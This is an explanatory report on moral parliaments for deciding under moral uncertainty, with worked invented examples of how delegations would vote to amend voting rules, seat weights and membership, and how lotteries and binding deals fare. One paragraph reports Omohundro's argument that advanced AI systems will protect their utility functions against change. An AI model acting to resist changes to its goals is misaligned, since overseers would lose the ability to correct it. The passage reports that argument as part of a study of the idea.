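# Moral parliaments that can amend themselves: voting, bargaining and which values survive

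## What a moral parliament is and what it could amend

A moral parliament is a model for deciding what to do when one is unsure which moral theory is right. The person deciding imagines an assembly where every theory she finds plausible has delegates, with more for the theories she finds more likely, and she does whatever the assembly would settle on after bargaining and a vote. Philosophers have mostly asked what such an assembly would decide about ordinary matters, such as what to eat or where to donate. But a delegate could also move to change the assembly's own rules. How the others would vote on that motion matters to anyone writing the rules, because an assembly that can change them may end up serving values quite different from those it started with.

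Moral parliaments are a model for dealing with moral uncertainty. A diner who knows exactly what is in a dish may still not know whether eating pork is wrong. Unlike the empirical question of whether the dish contains pork, this question can't be answered by learning more about the dish. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) uses such a diner, Kira, as its running example. She is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least, and she divides her belief among four moral theories.

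| Theory | Kira's credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only human welfare counts | 40% | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs count too, clams hardly at all | 30% | wrong | permissible | wrong |
| Animal Welfare: pigs and clams both count | 10% | wrong | wrong | permissible |
| No Pork: eating pork is never allowed | 20% | wrong | permissible | permissible |

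Kira's credence in a theory is the probability she gives to it being right. An option's choiceworthiness is how good the option is according to one theory, on that theory's own scale. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), the standard book on the subject, describes choiceworthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing the option. A moral theory here is any view that ranks options by choiceworthiness.

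### Deciding without a parliament

The simplest policy is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence, which the literature calls My Favourite Theory. Under this policy Kira orders the pie, although she thinks it 60% likely that ordering it is wrong. The policy's main attraction is that it needs no common measure between theories. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total welfare, and 10% in egoism. If the utilitarian credence is split equally among ten slightly different versions, each gets 9%, so egoism becomes the favourite and the person has to do something she is 90% sure is wrong. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the policy, reply that two versions count as one theory if she is certain she will never face a case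 where they differ. MacAskill and colleagues think this makes things worse, since nearly all versions differ in some rare case. A person could then have to follow a theory she gives 2% credence, even if the other 98% is split equally among ninety-eight theories that are nearly identical to each other and all conflict with it.

The main rival, maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. For each option, Kira multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Newberry and Ord think she would probably end up with the curry, though their example has no numbers. In the following invented numbers, all four theories share one scale and the curry scores 0 throughout. On the welfare theories, Kira's extra enjoyment is worth 1 for the linguine and 2 for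 the pie. A dish scores −20 on any theory that condemns it for its animals or its pork, and the linguine scores 0 on No Pork. The pie then totals 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 20 = −11.2 and the linguine 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.3, so the curry wins with 0. If the penalty is −5 instead, the linguine totals +0.2 and beats the curry.

Kira can't work out from the theories whether to use −20 or −5. If a theory ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes, its ranking fixes the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes, but doubling every number on its scale would leave the ranking unchanged. So the exchange rate between two theories looks arbitrary, yet in the example the choice of dinner depends on it. MacAskill and colleagues answer that some comparisons are obvious. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals matter can still agree on what a human life is worth, which gives them a shared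 unit. They concede that other comparisons are not obvious or perhaps impossible, and comparing an absolute ban on pork with a sum of pleasures seems to me a plausible example of those.

Even with an agreed exchange rate, a theory with enormous stakes can dominate the calculation. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a man named Doug who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He gives 99% credence to utilitarianism and 1% to an absolutism on which lying is never permissible. If absolutism makes the lie infinitely bad, that 1% outweighs everything else, and so would a millionth of 1%. Philosophers call this fanaticism. MacAskill and colleagues reply, correctly, that tiny chances of infinite outcomes also upset decisions under empirical uncertainty, so the problem is not unique to morality. But Doug still has no answer, which is one reason to consider a procedure in which a theory's influence depends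 only on its credence.

### Delegates, seats and negotiation

Newberry and Ord report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom (2009) published the idea in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, calling it "a kind of metaphor" that he did not take to be literally correct. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote. In his example, a person has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly let her live selfishly, but she might give some of her income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on everything else to get that.

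In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides, Greaves objected that the post's model did not specify how the delegates bargain or vote. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) responded in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* by replacing the voting with a formula that economists use for negotiations. The formula needs a disagreement point, meaning what each theory receives if there is no agreement, and they found no obvious fact that settles what this should be. They tentatively concluded that the resulting approach is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Newberry and Ord also responded, but kept the voting, and theirs is the fullest account of a moral parliament.

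In Newberry and Ord's version, Kira's parliament has 100 members: 40 for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. The delegates for each theory form a delegation. Its share of the seats, called its seat weight, starts out equal to Kira's credence in the theory. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before the vote, delegates can trade support on one motion for support on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. They negotiate on the assumption that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even ten delegates have something to offer in a trade. For Kira's dinner, sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and the ten from Animal Welfare strongly oppose the linguine. No delegate strongly objects to the curry, and Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on it, although it is few delegates' first choice.

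This deals with several of the earlier complaints. Ninety utilitarian delegates have ninety votes whether they form one delegation or ten. Nobody has to set an exchange rate between theories, and a delegation gains no seats by calling every issue a catastrophe.

A moral parliament can make inconsistent choices. Newberry and Ord describe three equal delegations whose rankings form a cycle, so that two thirds prefer the first option to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. A parliament that takes such choices one at a time can keep cycling through the options, or make a series of decisions that every delegation likes less than some other series. The inconsistency disappears if the delegates settle all of a life's decisions in a single bargain, but that bargain would be too large for any actual person to work out.

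### Three kinds of amendment

Newberry and Ord note that somebody must choose the voting method and the length of a term, but they mostly set this aside. Rival approaches take the options and credences as given, so Newberry and Ord do the same, and treat the situation "as if the Parliament manifests mid-session" whenever a decision comes up. At the end of the paper, they list when to repeal policies as an open question. Repeal reverses a decision but leaves the rules alone, while an amendment changes how later decisions are made. It can change the voting rule, the seat weights or the membership.

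A parliament may have an ordinary rule for everyday decisions and an amendment rule for changing any rule, including itself, or a single rule may serve both purposes. Changing the ordinary rule can alter the parliament fundamentally. Newberry and Ord show that the rival approaches are themselves parliaments with unusual rules. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest delegation decides everything. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is one in which delegates honestly score every option, the highest total wins, and no deals are allowed. So a delegation with enough votes to replace the ordinary rule could turn the parliament into My Favourite Theory through the proper procedure, and the parliament would then face every objection to that approach.

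Seat weights can change without an amendment. Suppose Kira reads an argument that raises her credence in Animal Welfare from 10% to 20% and lowers her credence in the other theories to match. If seats follow credence, Animal Welfare's delegation doubles without a vote. The delegates amend the seat weights when they vote to move seats even though Kira's credences haven't changed, or to stop seats from following her credences in future. Either amendment breaks the link between a theory's influence and its probability, which the parliament's defence against fanaticism depends on.

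Membership determines which theories have a delegation. Delegates might admit a theory that Kira has only just come across, or expel one that they find intolerable. Expulsion differs from other cuts in seat weight because it reduces the weight to zero. MacAskill and colleagues point out that, on the usual understanding, giving a theory zero credence means being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind about it. Expulsion also leaves a theory with no delegate to propose its return, whereas even a single delegate would still have a vote to trade.

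### Why a parliament might rewrite itself

There is a well-known argument against all such changes for an agent with one goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, holds that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, the numerical measures of how desirable they find each outcome. An agent judges a proposed change by its present goal, and by that goal a future in which it pursues something else nearly always looks worse. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books and then works against everything it had wanted. He allows some exceptions, such as an agent that deliberately adds a taste for costly revenge to deter its enemies. A parliament has no single goal to which the argument could apply. Each delegation has a reason to protect its own theory, but these reasons conflict,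 since ten extra seats for Human Welfare are ten fewer for the rest. Even if the parliament's rules are the nearest thing the agent has to a goal, the delegates who vote on them have no evident reason to protect them apart from the decisions they lead to.

### The example parliament

These conflicts are easier to calculate in a smaller parliament than Kira's. Neither this invented example nor the arithmetic below comes from the literature. The parliament has 100 seats: 55 for theory A, 30 for theory B and 15 for theory C, matching credences of 55%, 30% and 15%. The delegates choose among four options.

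| Option | Choiceworthiness on A (55 seats) | On B (30 seats) | On C (15 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| m | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each column uses its own theory's scale, with 1 for the best available option and 0 for the worst. The 0.7 in the first column means A ranks the compromise m equal to a gamble with a 70% chance of a and a 30% chance of b or c. It doesn't show whether m is as good for A as for B. The example assumes that all delegates of a theory value the options alike and vote together.

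My Favourite Theory picks a, as does a simple majority vote without negotiation, by 55 to 45. Maximising expected choiceworthiness picks m if we make the substantive assumption that the three columns share a common scale. m then scores 0.7, against 0.55 for a, 0.30 for b and 0.15 for c, and it would keep winning until the credence in A passed 70%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a two-theory case with the same structure, in which a compromise is worth 0.7 to both theories. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, their bargaining formula selects the compromise at any credence from 0.3 to 0.7.

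Depending on the rule, A's delegates therefore get 1 or 0.7, and the other two delegations get 0 or 0.7. The seats also determine who can change the rule. Under a simple majority, A's 55 delegates can pass any amendment alone. A two-thirds requirement takes 67 votes, so they would need either B, for a total of 85, or C, for a total of 70. B and C have 45 seats together and cannot pass an amendment without A under either requirement.

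## How each delegation values a change of rules

We can count seats to find out which delegations can pass an amendment, but to forecast a vote we also need to know which amendments they want. Unless her theory values a rule for its own sake, a delegate considers the decisions she expects the parliament to make under each rule and prefers the rule whose decisions are more choiceworthy on her theory.

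### What each rule is worth

The payoffs below follow from the example parliament's invented options, not from any source. They assume a single decision in which delegates vote for their favourite option unless a deal binds them.

| Rule, and what the delegates do | A (55 seats) | B (30 seats) | C (15 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional chances voting, no deal | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
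| Proportional chances voting, binding deal on m | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Under simple majority, A's delegates can pass option a on their own. Under proportional chances voting, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so without a deal each delegation expects a payoff equal to its share of the seats. All three would do better with a deal to vote for m. The deal has to be binding, because each delegation would gain by breaking it while the others kept it. If A's delegates promised to vote for m and then voted for a, they would expect a payoff of 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.865. The last row also assumes that the delegates settle on m. A's delegates could hold out for a coin flip between a and m, which is worth 0.85 to them and 0.35 to each of the others, who would still do better than with no deal.

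A's delegates therefore rank simple majority first, the deal second and the lottery without a deal last. B's and C's delegates rank the deal first and simple majority last. Suppose the parliament uses proportional chances voting and A's delegates move to replace it with simple majority. The motion gets 55 votes whether or not anyone expects a deal, because A's delegates value simple majority at 1, the deal at 0.7 and the lottery at 0.55. It passes if amendments need a simple majority and fails if they need two thirds.

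How delegates value other motions does depend on whether they expect a deal. One such motion is to adopt maximising expected choiceworthiness, which picks m if the theories share a scale. It would win all 100 votes if the delegates expected no deal, but they would all be indifferent to it if they expected a deal on m.

These rankings apply when the delegates know which rule they have. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates believe that a lottery settles each vote, but the parliament takes the option with the most votes. This keeps the incentive to compromise and avoids the risk that an option with hardly any support wins. But if negotiations broke down in the example parliament, B's delegates would defend a rule they thought was worth 0.30 to them when it was worth 0, and A's delegates would campaign to introduce simple majority, which would change nothing. Because the delegates are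 imaginary, Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they don't know how everyday decisions are settled. It is harder to see how delegates could vote sensibly on replacing a rule they have mistaken for another.

### How far ahead the delegates look

A one-step delegate values a rule by the decisions that would follow if nobody amended the rules again. A farsighted delegate also considers which amendments could pass under the new rule.

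Suppose amendments need two thirds, and the parliament has ten decisions left, all like the first, on each of which it would settle on m. A's delegates propose a motion that lowers this requirement to a simple majority and, to win over C's delegates, gives them the next decision outright. One-step delegates of C compare 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3 with the 7 they would otherwise get, and vote yes. The motion passes with 70 votes. A's 55 delegates then make simple majority the rule for ordinary decisions and choose a nine times, so C's delegates end up with 1. Farsighted delegates of C would foresee this and refuse. A's delegates also need foresight to make the offer, because they lose 0.7 by giving up the next decision and gain only after the second amendment.

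Foresight can also block an amendment whose immediate effects every delegation would welcome. Suppose the two-thirds requirement causes delays that slightly harm every delegation. One-step delegates would vote unanimously to lower it. Farsighted delegates of B and C would keep it, because the delays harm them much less than simple majority rule by A would. Anyone who borrows economists' formal models of voters choosing a voting rule has to decide how far ahead the voters look, and the same is true for votes on expelling a theory.

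A delegate with full foresight has to predict how every delegation would vote at each later stage, working back from the last decision. This is manageable with ten decisions and a known list of options, but an agent with an open-ended life has no last decision to start from.

### Good outcomes or power

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) models each theory as a trader who owns a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. The trader ranks every use of the resources exactly as the theory does and does not value control of them for its own sake. In one case, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which she should fund a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong and she should fund contraception. If each trader spends half of Jane's money on its favourite charity,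 the two donations cancel out. Both traders think malaria nets are better than nothing, so they agree to give up their freedom to spend as they like and put all the money into nets, a deal that a trader who valued control of the money would have refused.

The same difference in motive can reverse a vote on the rules. Suppose the delegates of the example parliament expect no deals, and one of them moves to abolish voting and always choose m. If delegates care about outcomes, the motion passes by 100 votes to 0, because they value m at 0.7 and continued voting at only 0.55, 0.30 or 0.15, depending on their delegation. If they care about power, all 100 vote against it, because every delegation would lose its chance of deciding anything.

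In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a delegate wants power or outcomes, since one who cares only about outcomes may still hoard influence for decisions she can't yet foresee. On LessWrong, a commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a thread that tried to formalise the model collectively, suggested treating influence as a currency. One unit might be a 1% chance that things go a theory's way. Delegates could then value other things in these units, though the commenter wasn't sure the idea would work. An outcome-minded delegation would trade all its units for a guaranteed result that it preferred to what it could get by using them, while a power-seeking delegation would not.

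A designer can have delegates care about either outcomes or power, and outcomes seem the better choice. Delegates who wanted power for its own sake would make decisions in their theory's name that the theory doesn't support. But delegates who care about outcomes are less like politicians, so what we know about real parliaments is a weaker guide to what they would do.

### Whose credences the delegates hold

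In the payoff table, each delegate judges every rule by her own theory alone. She could instead share the agent's uncertainty, with 55% credence in A, 30% in B and 15% in C, whichever delegation she sits in. If the theories share a scale, she can then average the payoffs in each row, weighted by these credences. The deal on m is worth 0.7, simple majority 0.55, and the lottery without a deal 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.415. All 100 delegates rank the options this way, so A's motion for simple majority gets no votes if they expect a deal and 100 if they expect none.

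Delegates like these have nothing to negotiate, so the parliament maximises expected choiceworthiness. This brings back the problem of the exchange rate between theories, so each delegate should be a partisan of its own theory.

Partisan delegates still have to predict the future, and their votes can depend on whether they use the agent's credences to do it. Suppose a parliament that uses the lottery without deals votes on a motion to freeze the seats at 55, 30 and 15. A delegate who is certain of theory A, and who thinks that arguments tend to lead towards the truth, expects A to gain seats as the agent learns more, so she votes against the freeze. B's and C's delegates expect the same for their own theories, so the motion fails unanimously, although the three delegations can't all gain seats. If the delegates forecast with the agent's credences instead, they are indifferent to the freeze.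 They expect no change in seats on average, because a coherent agent who expected to become more confident in A would be more confident already.

### Fair procedure as a value

Some theories may treat imposing a decision as wrong in itself. Suppose that on theory A, overriding 45 objecting delegates lowers the worth of a decision by f. Simple majority is then worth 1 − f to A's delegates, and the deal is worth 0.7. If f exceeds 0.3, they prefer the deal, and support for their own motion falls from 55 votes to none. If they expected no deal, they would abandon the motion only if f exceeded 0.45.

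The usual models don't easily represent a delegation that cares about how a decision is made. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory ranks gambles by expected utility, so a lottery is worth the average of its possible outcomes and its fairness adds nothing. To give weight to procedure, a modeller has to list "a, imposed by a majority" and "a, chosen by lot" as separate options with separate scores.

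Theories may also object to lotteries. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a bystander who can push a man, George, in front of a trolley to save two strangers. She gives 10% credence to a theory on which she should push him and 90% to one on which she must not. The theories have nothing to trade, so a lottery in proportion to credence leaves a 10% chance that she kills George. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a variant in which she takes whichever option is most likely to win the lottery, and so leaves George alone. A theory that condemned any gamble with George's life would rate proportional chances voting far lower than the expected outcomes of the vote suggest.

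Commenters in the LessWrong thread noticed a further difficulty with theories that have absolute prohibitions. Someone who will not lie even to prevent ten later lies is not trying to minimise the number of lies, so adding up expected lies under each rule misdescribes her view. One commenter proposed scoring each whole course of action 1 if it breaks no prohibition and 0 otherwise. A delegation that scored this way would be indifferent between a rule under which the agent will certainly lie once and one under which she will certainly lie a hundred times. If C's delegates reasoned like this, they would often have no stake in an amendment, and A's delegates might win the votes they need for a two-thirds majority by offering very little in return.

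### One amendment at a time or all together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which the outcome depends on how decisions are grouped. Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. According to total utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better and the extinction donation is much better. According to common-sense morality, killing is much worse and helping the homeless is slightly better.

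| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce extinction risk | (+10, −10) | (+9, +9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, +10) |

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the theories' gains over the disagreement point, with each gain raised to the power of that theory's credence. Suppose Jenny first decides only about the killing, and the disagreement point is the worst available result for each theory. If she kills with probability p, the gain on utilitarianism is proportional to p and the gain on common-sense morality to 1 − p. With equal credences the product is largest at p = 0.5, so she should flip a coin. She should also flip a coin if she decides only about the donation. Each theory has far more at stake in one choice than in the other, but this makes no difference because the formula does not compare the two choices.

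If the four combinations form a single choice, the Nash solution is to let two die and donate to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. Two separate coin flips would average 0 on both, calculated from the table's scores. The single bargain follows each theory on the choice where it has more at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt get the Nash solution by using each theory's worst score on the Pareto frontier as the disagreement point. Greaves gets the same solution in her slides by using the random dictator lottery instead.

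An agent who put these numbers on one scale and maximised expected choiceworthiness would let two die and fund extinction risk reduction however she grouped the choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore count the dependence on grouping against bargaining. Their 2019 verdict against bargaining was tentative, and in the abstract of the version published in 2024 they call the comparison an open question.

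Amendments offer the same opportunity for trade. Suppose one amendment, worth +0.2 each to B and C and −0.05 to A, would let any delegation delay a vote while it looks for a compromise. Another, worth +0.2 to A and −0.05 each to B and C, would let the largest delegation set the order of business. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the two effects add up. If amendments need two thirds, both fail separately, because the right to delay gets 45 votes from B and C and the agenda power gets 55 from A. As a package they are worth +0.15 to every delegation and pass unanimously. Neither part can then be repealed alone, because only A's 55 votes would support repealing the right to delay, and only the other 45 would support repealing the agenda power. If amendments need only a simple majority, A's delegates can pass the agenda power alone and have no reason to trade.

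The value of a real amendment usually depends on which others pass. A commenter in the LessWrong thread gave the example of one bill declaring that cows are people and another forbidding the eating of people. A delegate who wants to eat cows will oppose the second bill if she expects the first to pass. Likewise, the value of lowering an amendment threshold depends on what the delegates can pass afterwards. The order of votes also matters, because a promise about a later vote is worth little if the other side can break it after getting what it wanted. Another commenter pointed out that delegates would start bargaining over the order of the bills.

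Separate votes can also cycle. Newberry and Ord describe a cycle among ordinary options with three equal delegations, and the same cycle can occur among three voting rules, P, Q and R.

| | Delegation 1 | Delegation 2 | Delegation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | P | Q | R |
| Second | Q | R | P |
| Worst | R | P | Q |

If the parliament starts with P, delegations 2 and 3 vote to replace it with R. Delegations 1 and 2 then replace R with Q, and delegations 1 and 3 replace Q with P. After three amendments the parliament is back at P, and if each amendment uses some resources, every delegation is worse off than if it had done nothing. Each motion wins two thirds of the votes, so a two-thirds requirement wouldn't prevent the cycle. Delegates who look only one step ahead would keep cycling, while farsighted ones might stop. The example parliament can't cycle like this under simple majority, because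 A's 55 delegates win every vote.

Bundling the amendments would end the cycling, as it does for ordinary decisions, but there are soon too many possible bundles to evaluate. Ten yes-or-no amendments can be combined in 1,024 ways. Newberry and Ord rely on common sense here and would convene the parliament for decisions with non-trivial moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. Amendments meet the first condition more easily than the second, because an amendment's effects depend on motions that nobody has proposed yet.

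Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a less arbitrary limit, which they call decisionism. On this view, the agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices together, so she should treat them as one. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so nobody has to bargain over one. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't define what it takes to be able to decide on something, and the boundary will often be vague for amendments. Even so, decisionism has an advantage in a parliament that can amend itself, because the agent's abilities fix the size of the bundle and the delegates don't vote on it. If they decided it by simple majority, A's delegates would vote to treat the right to delay and the agenda power separately, and would win by 55 to 45.

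## Changing the voting rule by a proportional lottery

Under a simple majority or two-thirds rule, a delegation needs a fixed number of votes to pass an amendment. Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer proportional chances voting, which has no such threshold. The delegates negotiate and vote, and each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The agent could do this by putting all 100 ballots in a hat and drawing one.

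A random dictator also takes one draw, and Newberry and Ord accept that the two procedures are mathematically similar. Under the proportional lottery, however, the delegates negotiate before the draw, so the drawn ballot may name a compromise. In the example parliament, a random dictator picks a, b or c and never the compromise m. *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a version without negotiation called the sortition model, in which someone with 20% credence in Kantianism follows Kantianism 20% of the time. The post also acknowledges a problem with this model. Suppose one theory scores punching someone at 0.0002 and not punching at 0.0001, while every other theory scores punching at 0 and not punching at 1,000. If the first theory is drawn, the agent throws the punch. A commenter replied that representatives who care a lot could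 buy the votes of those who hardly care.

Newberry and Ord argue that their method protects minorities and encourages compromise. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, a group with over half the votes decides every outcome. Under a lottery, any option with votes has some chance of winning. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, measure a group's power by the winning probability it can guarantee for its chosen option. By this measure, C's 15 delegates can guarantee option c a 15% chance under the lottery but cannot guarantee it any chance under majority rule. The lottery also gives even a large delegation a reason to compromise with a small one, because any ballot for an option the large delegation hates might be drawn.

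Both arguments concern ordinary decisions. If the parliament also uses the lottery to change its rules, C's delegates can guarantee any amendment they like a 15% chance of passing, including one that lets them make every later decision.

### A motion for majority rule

Suppose the lottery is both the ordinary rule and the amendment rule, and the delegates have a working deal on m. A's delegates move that the parliament decide by majority from now on. Only they would gain, so the motion receives their 55 votes and passes with probability 0.55. If it passes, a motion to restore the lottery needs a majority, and B's and C's delegates have only 45 votes. If it fails, A's delegates can try again.

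The figures below, like the later ones for the example parliament, are this report's own calculations. They assume fixed seats, independent draws and delegates who care only about the decisions that follow.

| Votes held on the same motion | Chance it has passed, 55 seats in favour | 30 seats | 15 seats | 1 seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 30% | 15% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 56% | 5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 80% | 10% |

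The lottery survives five votes on A's motion with probability 0.45⁵, or about 2%. A motion backed only by C's 15 seats has an 80% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Even a lone delegate's motion is more likely than not to pass within 69 tries. Limiting how often a motion may return would slow these changes down.

Repetition does much less harm when the other delegates can reverse an amendment. Suppose the parliament votes every year on whether the largest delegation sets the order of business, and only A's delegates are in favour. Over many years the power would be in force about 55% of the time, which fairly reflects A's share of the seats. But an amendment that lets one delegation block its repeal needs to pass only once, and it almost certainly will if its supporters keep proposing it.

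Heitzig and colleagues mention a lottery between this one and majority rule, in which ballots are drawn until one option has two. On a yes-or-no motion, this cuts the chance of winning with 15 seats to about 6%, though the chance of winning at least once in ten tries is still nearly half. A's chance on a single vote rises slightly, to just over 57%.

### Why delegates would break a deal on m

The deal on m works only if it binds the delegates. The table shows what each delegation would expect if some of them broke it.

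| Who votes for their favourite instead of m | Payoff to A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A's delegates only | 0.865 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| B's delegates only | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| C's delegates only | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.745 |
| Everyone | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Each ballot that a delegation moves from m to its favourite replaces a 1% chance of 0.7 with a 1% chance of 1. That gains the delegation 0.003, whatever the other delegates do. So every delegation defects, and all end up worse off than if they had all kept the deal.

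Heitzig and colleagues argue that random ballots in general give voters no incentive to choose a consensus option, even if it is everybody's second choice. I think this defeats Newberry and Ord's argument about compromise unless deals are binding. They allow delegates to make deals but don't explain why a delegate would keep one.

The same temptation exists when the parliament votes on a permanent rule. Suppose the ballot offers "always a", "always b", "always c" and "always m". If each delegation votes for its own rule, the delegations expect 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 respectively in every later decision, all below the 0.7 they would get from "always m". A delegate who broke a deal on an ordinary decision might lose the others' cooperation on the next one, but if A's delegates break a deal to vote for "always m" and win, they will never need the others' cooperation again.

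### The price of not bringing the motion

The power to propose an amendment can change decisions even if no amendment passes. If A's delegates bring their motion for majority rule once, and the deal on m resumes if it fails, they expect 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.865 per decision. B's and C's delegates expect 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315 each. So A's delegates can offer to drop the motion if the parliament agrees to choose a with probability 0.55 and m with probability 0.45 in each decision. This mixture gives each group exactly what it expects from the vote, so B's and C's delegates would gain nothing by refusing it. If A's delegates could bring the motion five times, they could demand a mixture worth 0.994 to them and 0.013 to each of the others.

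In a comment in the LessWrong thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom wanted to stipulate that delegates don't engage in blackmail, although he had no full specification of this. A ban on blackmail probably wouldn't cover A's demand. A blackmailer typically threatens to do something she would otherwise not want to do, whereas A's delegates would want to bring this motion even if they could get nothing for dropping it.

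Their demand depends on the motion being a yes-or-no question. Newberry and Ord let delegates add options to a motion, so B's delegates could add "always b" and C's could add "always c". They would vote for these options, because each ballot they move from keeping the lottery to their own permanent rule gains them 0.003 per decision. A's delegates would expect only 0.55 from such a vote, less than the 0.7 they already have, so they would do better not to bring the motion. This protection would fail if A had more than 70 seats, because its delegates would then expect more than 0.7 from the vote.

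It is also weaker if the other delegates have to respond with separate motions. Suppose the parliament votes on whether to let A decide everything, then whether to let B, then whether to let C, and repeats the sequence until a motion passes. Each delegation supports only its own motion. A's delegates win with probability 0.55 ÷ (1 − 0.45 × 0.70 × 0.85), or about 0.75, B's with about 0.18 and C's with about 0.06. In the reverse order, A's probability falls to 0.45. So A's delegates would prefer this contest to the deal on m if their motion came first, but not if it came last. An agent who allows yes-or-no motions on permanent rules therefore has to be careful about who controls the order of the motions.

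### What could make a deal binding

The delegates exist only in the agent's imagination or in her software, so they can't take a broken deal to court as people usually can, and she has to enforce their deals herself. This is easy for a single vote, because she can count each ballot as the delegate promised to cast it. A promise never to bring a motion is harder to enforce because it has to last, and the delegates may later vote to change the rule that makes deals binding.

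Nobody would vote to abolish that rule for everyone, since all three delegations do worse without deals. But A's delegates would vote to exempt themselves, because they could then vote for a and expect 0.865 while B's and C's delegates still had to vote for m. Under the lottery, the exemption would pass with probability 0.55. The agent could prevent this by making deals cover votes on amendments too, and by refusing to count any ballot that breaks one. She would then be enforcing a rule that the delegates could change only by general agreement.

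A commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested selling votes as the easiest way to get enforceable contracts, because a delegate can't change a vote she has already sold. This works for trades between issues. For example, C's delegates could give A's delegates 15 ballots on one motion in return for 15 on another. But it doesn't help m, because whoever owns a ballot gains by casting it for her own favourite.

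Repeated dealings could also give delegates a reason to keep their word. Suppose that after every decision there is some fixed chance of another, and that any defection ends the deal on m for good. To keep the deal on ordinary decisions, A's delegates would need that chance to be at least 52%, B's 18% and C's 8%. But this threat can't stop A's motion for majority rule. If the motion passes, A's delegates get 1 from then on and nobody can punish them. If it fails and the deal ends, they still get 0.55. Their average is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.7975, which is more than the 0.7 they get from the deal, however many decisions remain.

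*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) gives each voter a consensus ballot and a fall-back ballot. If every consensus ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise one fall-back ballot, drawn at random, decides. In the paper's example, six of ten people prefer the status quo, four prefer a rival, and all of them like an amended version almost as much as their favourite. If the fall-back were a majority vote, the six would refuse to agree. With the random ballot, refusing gives them a 40% chance of getting the rival, so they have a reason to accept the amended version. Heitzig and Simmons prove that, when voters mark their true favourites on the fall-back ballots and some option is better for everyone than the lottery, no group of voters can gain by departing from a suitable consensus. They don't assume that voters can make binding contracts.

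In the example parliament, m would win in this way, because 0.7 is better for every delegation than the lottery. But a single delegate who preferred the lottery could block the agreement. Heitzig and colleagues developed a more flexible method, Maximal Partial Consensus (MaxParC), which allows partial agreement. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 20 means "count me as approving this option if fewer than 20% of voters don't approve it". The organisers work out who approves what, draw a ballot at random, and choose the option with the most approvals overall from those that this voter approves.

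Suppose every delegate in the example parliament rates her favourite at 100, m at 1 and the rest at 0. Each then approves m only if everyone else does, so all approve it and m is certain to win. If B's delegates withdrew their approval, the other delegates' approval would lapse too, every ballot would go back to its owner's favourite, and B's delegates would expect 0.30 instead of 0.7.

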